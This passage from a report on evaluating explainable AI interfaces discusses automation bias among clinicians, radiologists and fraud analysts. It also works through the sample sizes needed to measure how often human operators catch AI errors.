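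Overall accuracy can hide a risk to one group of users. *Comparing Explanatory and Exploratory Explainable User Interfaces for AI-Supported Clinical Decision-Making* (Fredriksdotter, Kuratomi Hernandez and Quintero, 2026) found no difference in average performance between two interfaces. But with the more interactive one, less experienced clinicians were less sceptical of the AI when they should have doubted it. Most of the AI's predictions were correct, so the average did not show this.

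Explanations can help some operators more than others. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that heatmaps cut automation bias among the least experienced readers from 41.7% to 20.0% on manipulated cases. The most experienced readers still made a biased decision in about one case in six.

Measuring how well people catch errors takes a lot of data when the AI is usually right. Suppose operators catch 50% of its errors without explanations and 60% with them. A test needs about 390 wrong outputs per group to have an 80% chance of detecting this improvement, even if every decision is independent. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, each group must review about 7,800 cases. A smaller organisation could pool results with others, or run a separate test with extra errors and adjust for the real error rate. The adjustment would be rough, because people may become more suspicious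 when they see many mistakes.

The follow-up matters because people's habits change. Tree SHAP, the first explanation the fraud analysts saw, slowed them more than the random reasons they saw near the end. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that the analysts had learned to ignore explanations by then. A test in the first week could therefore overstate how much time explanations take and how much attention operators will keep giving them.
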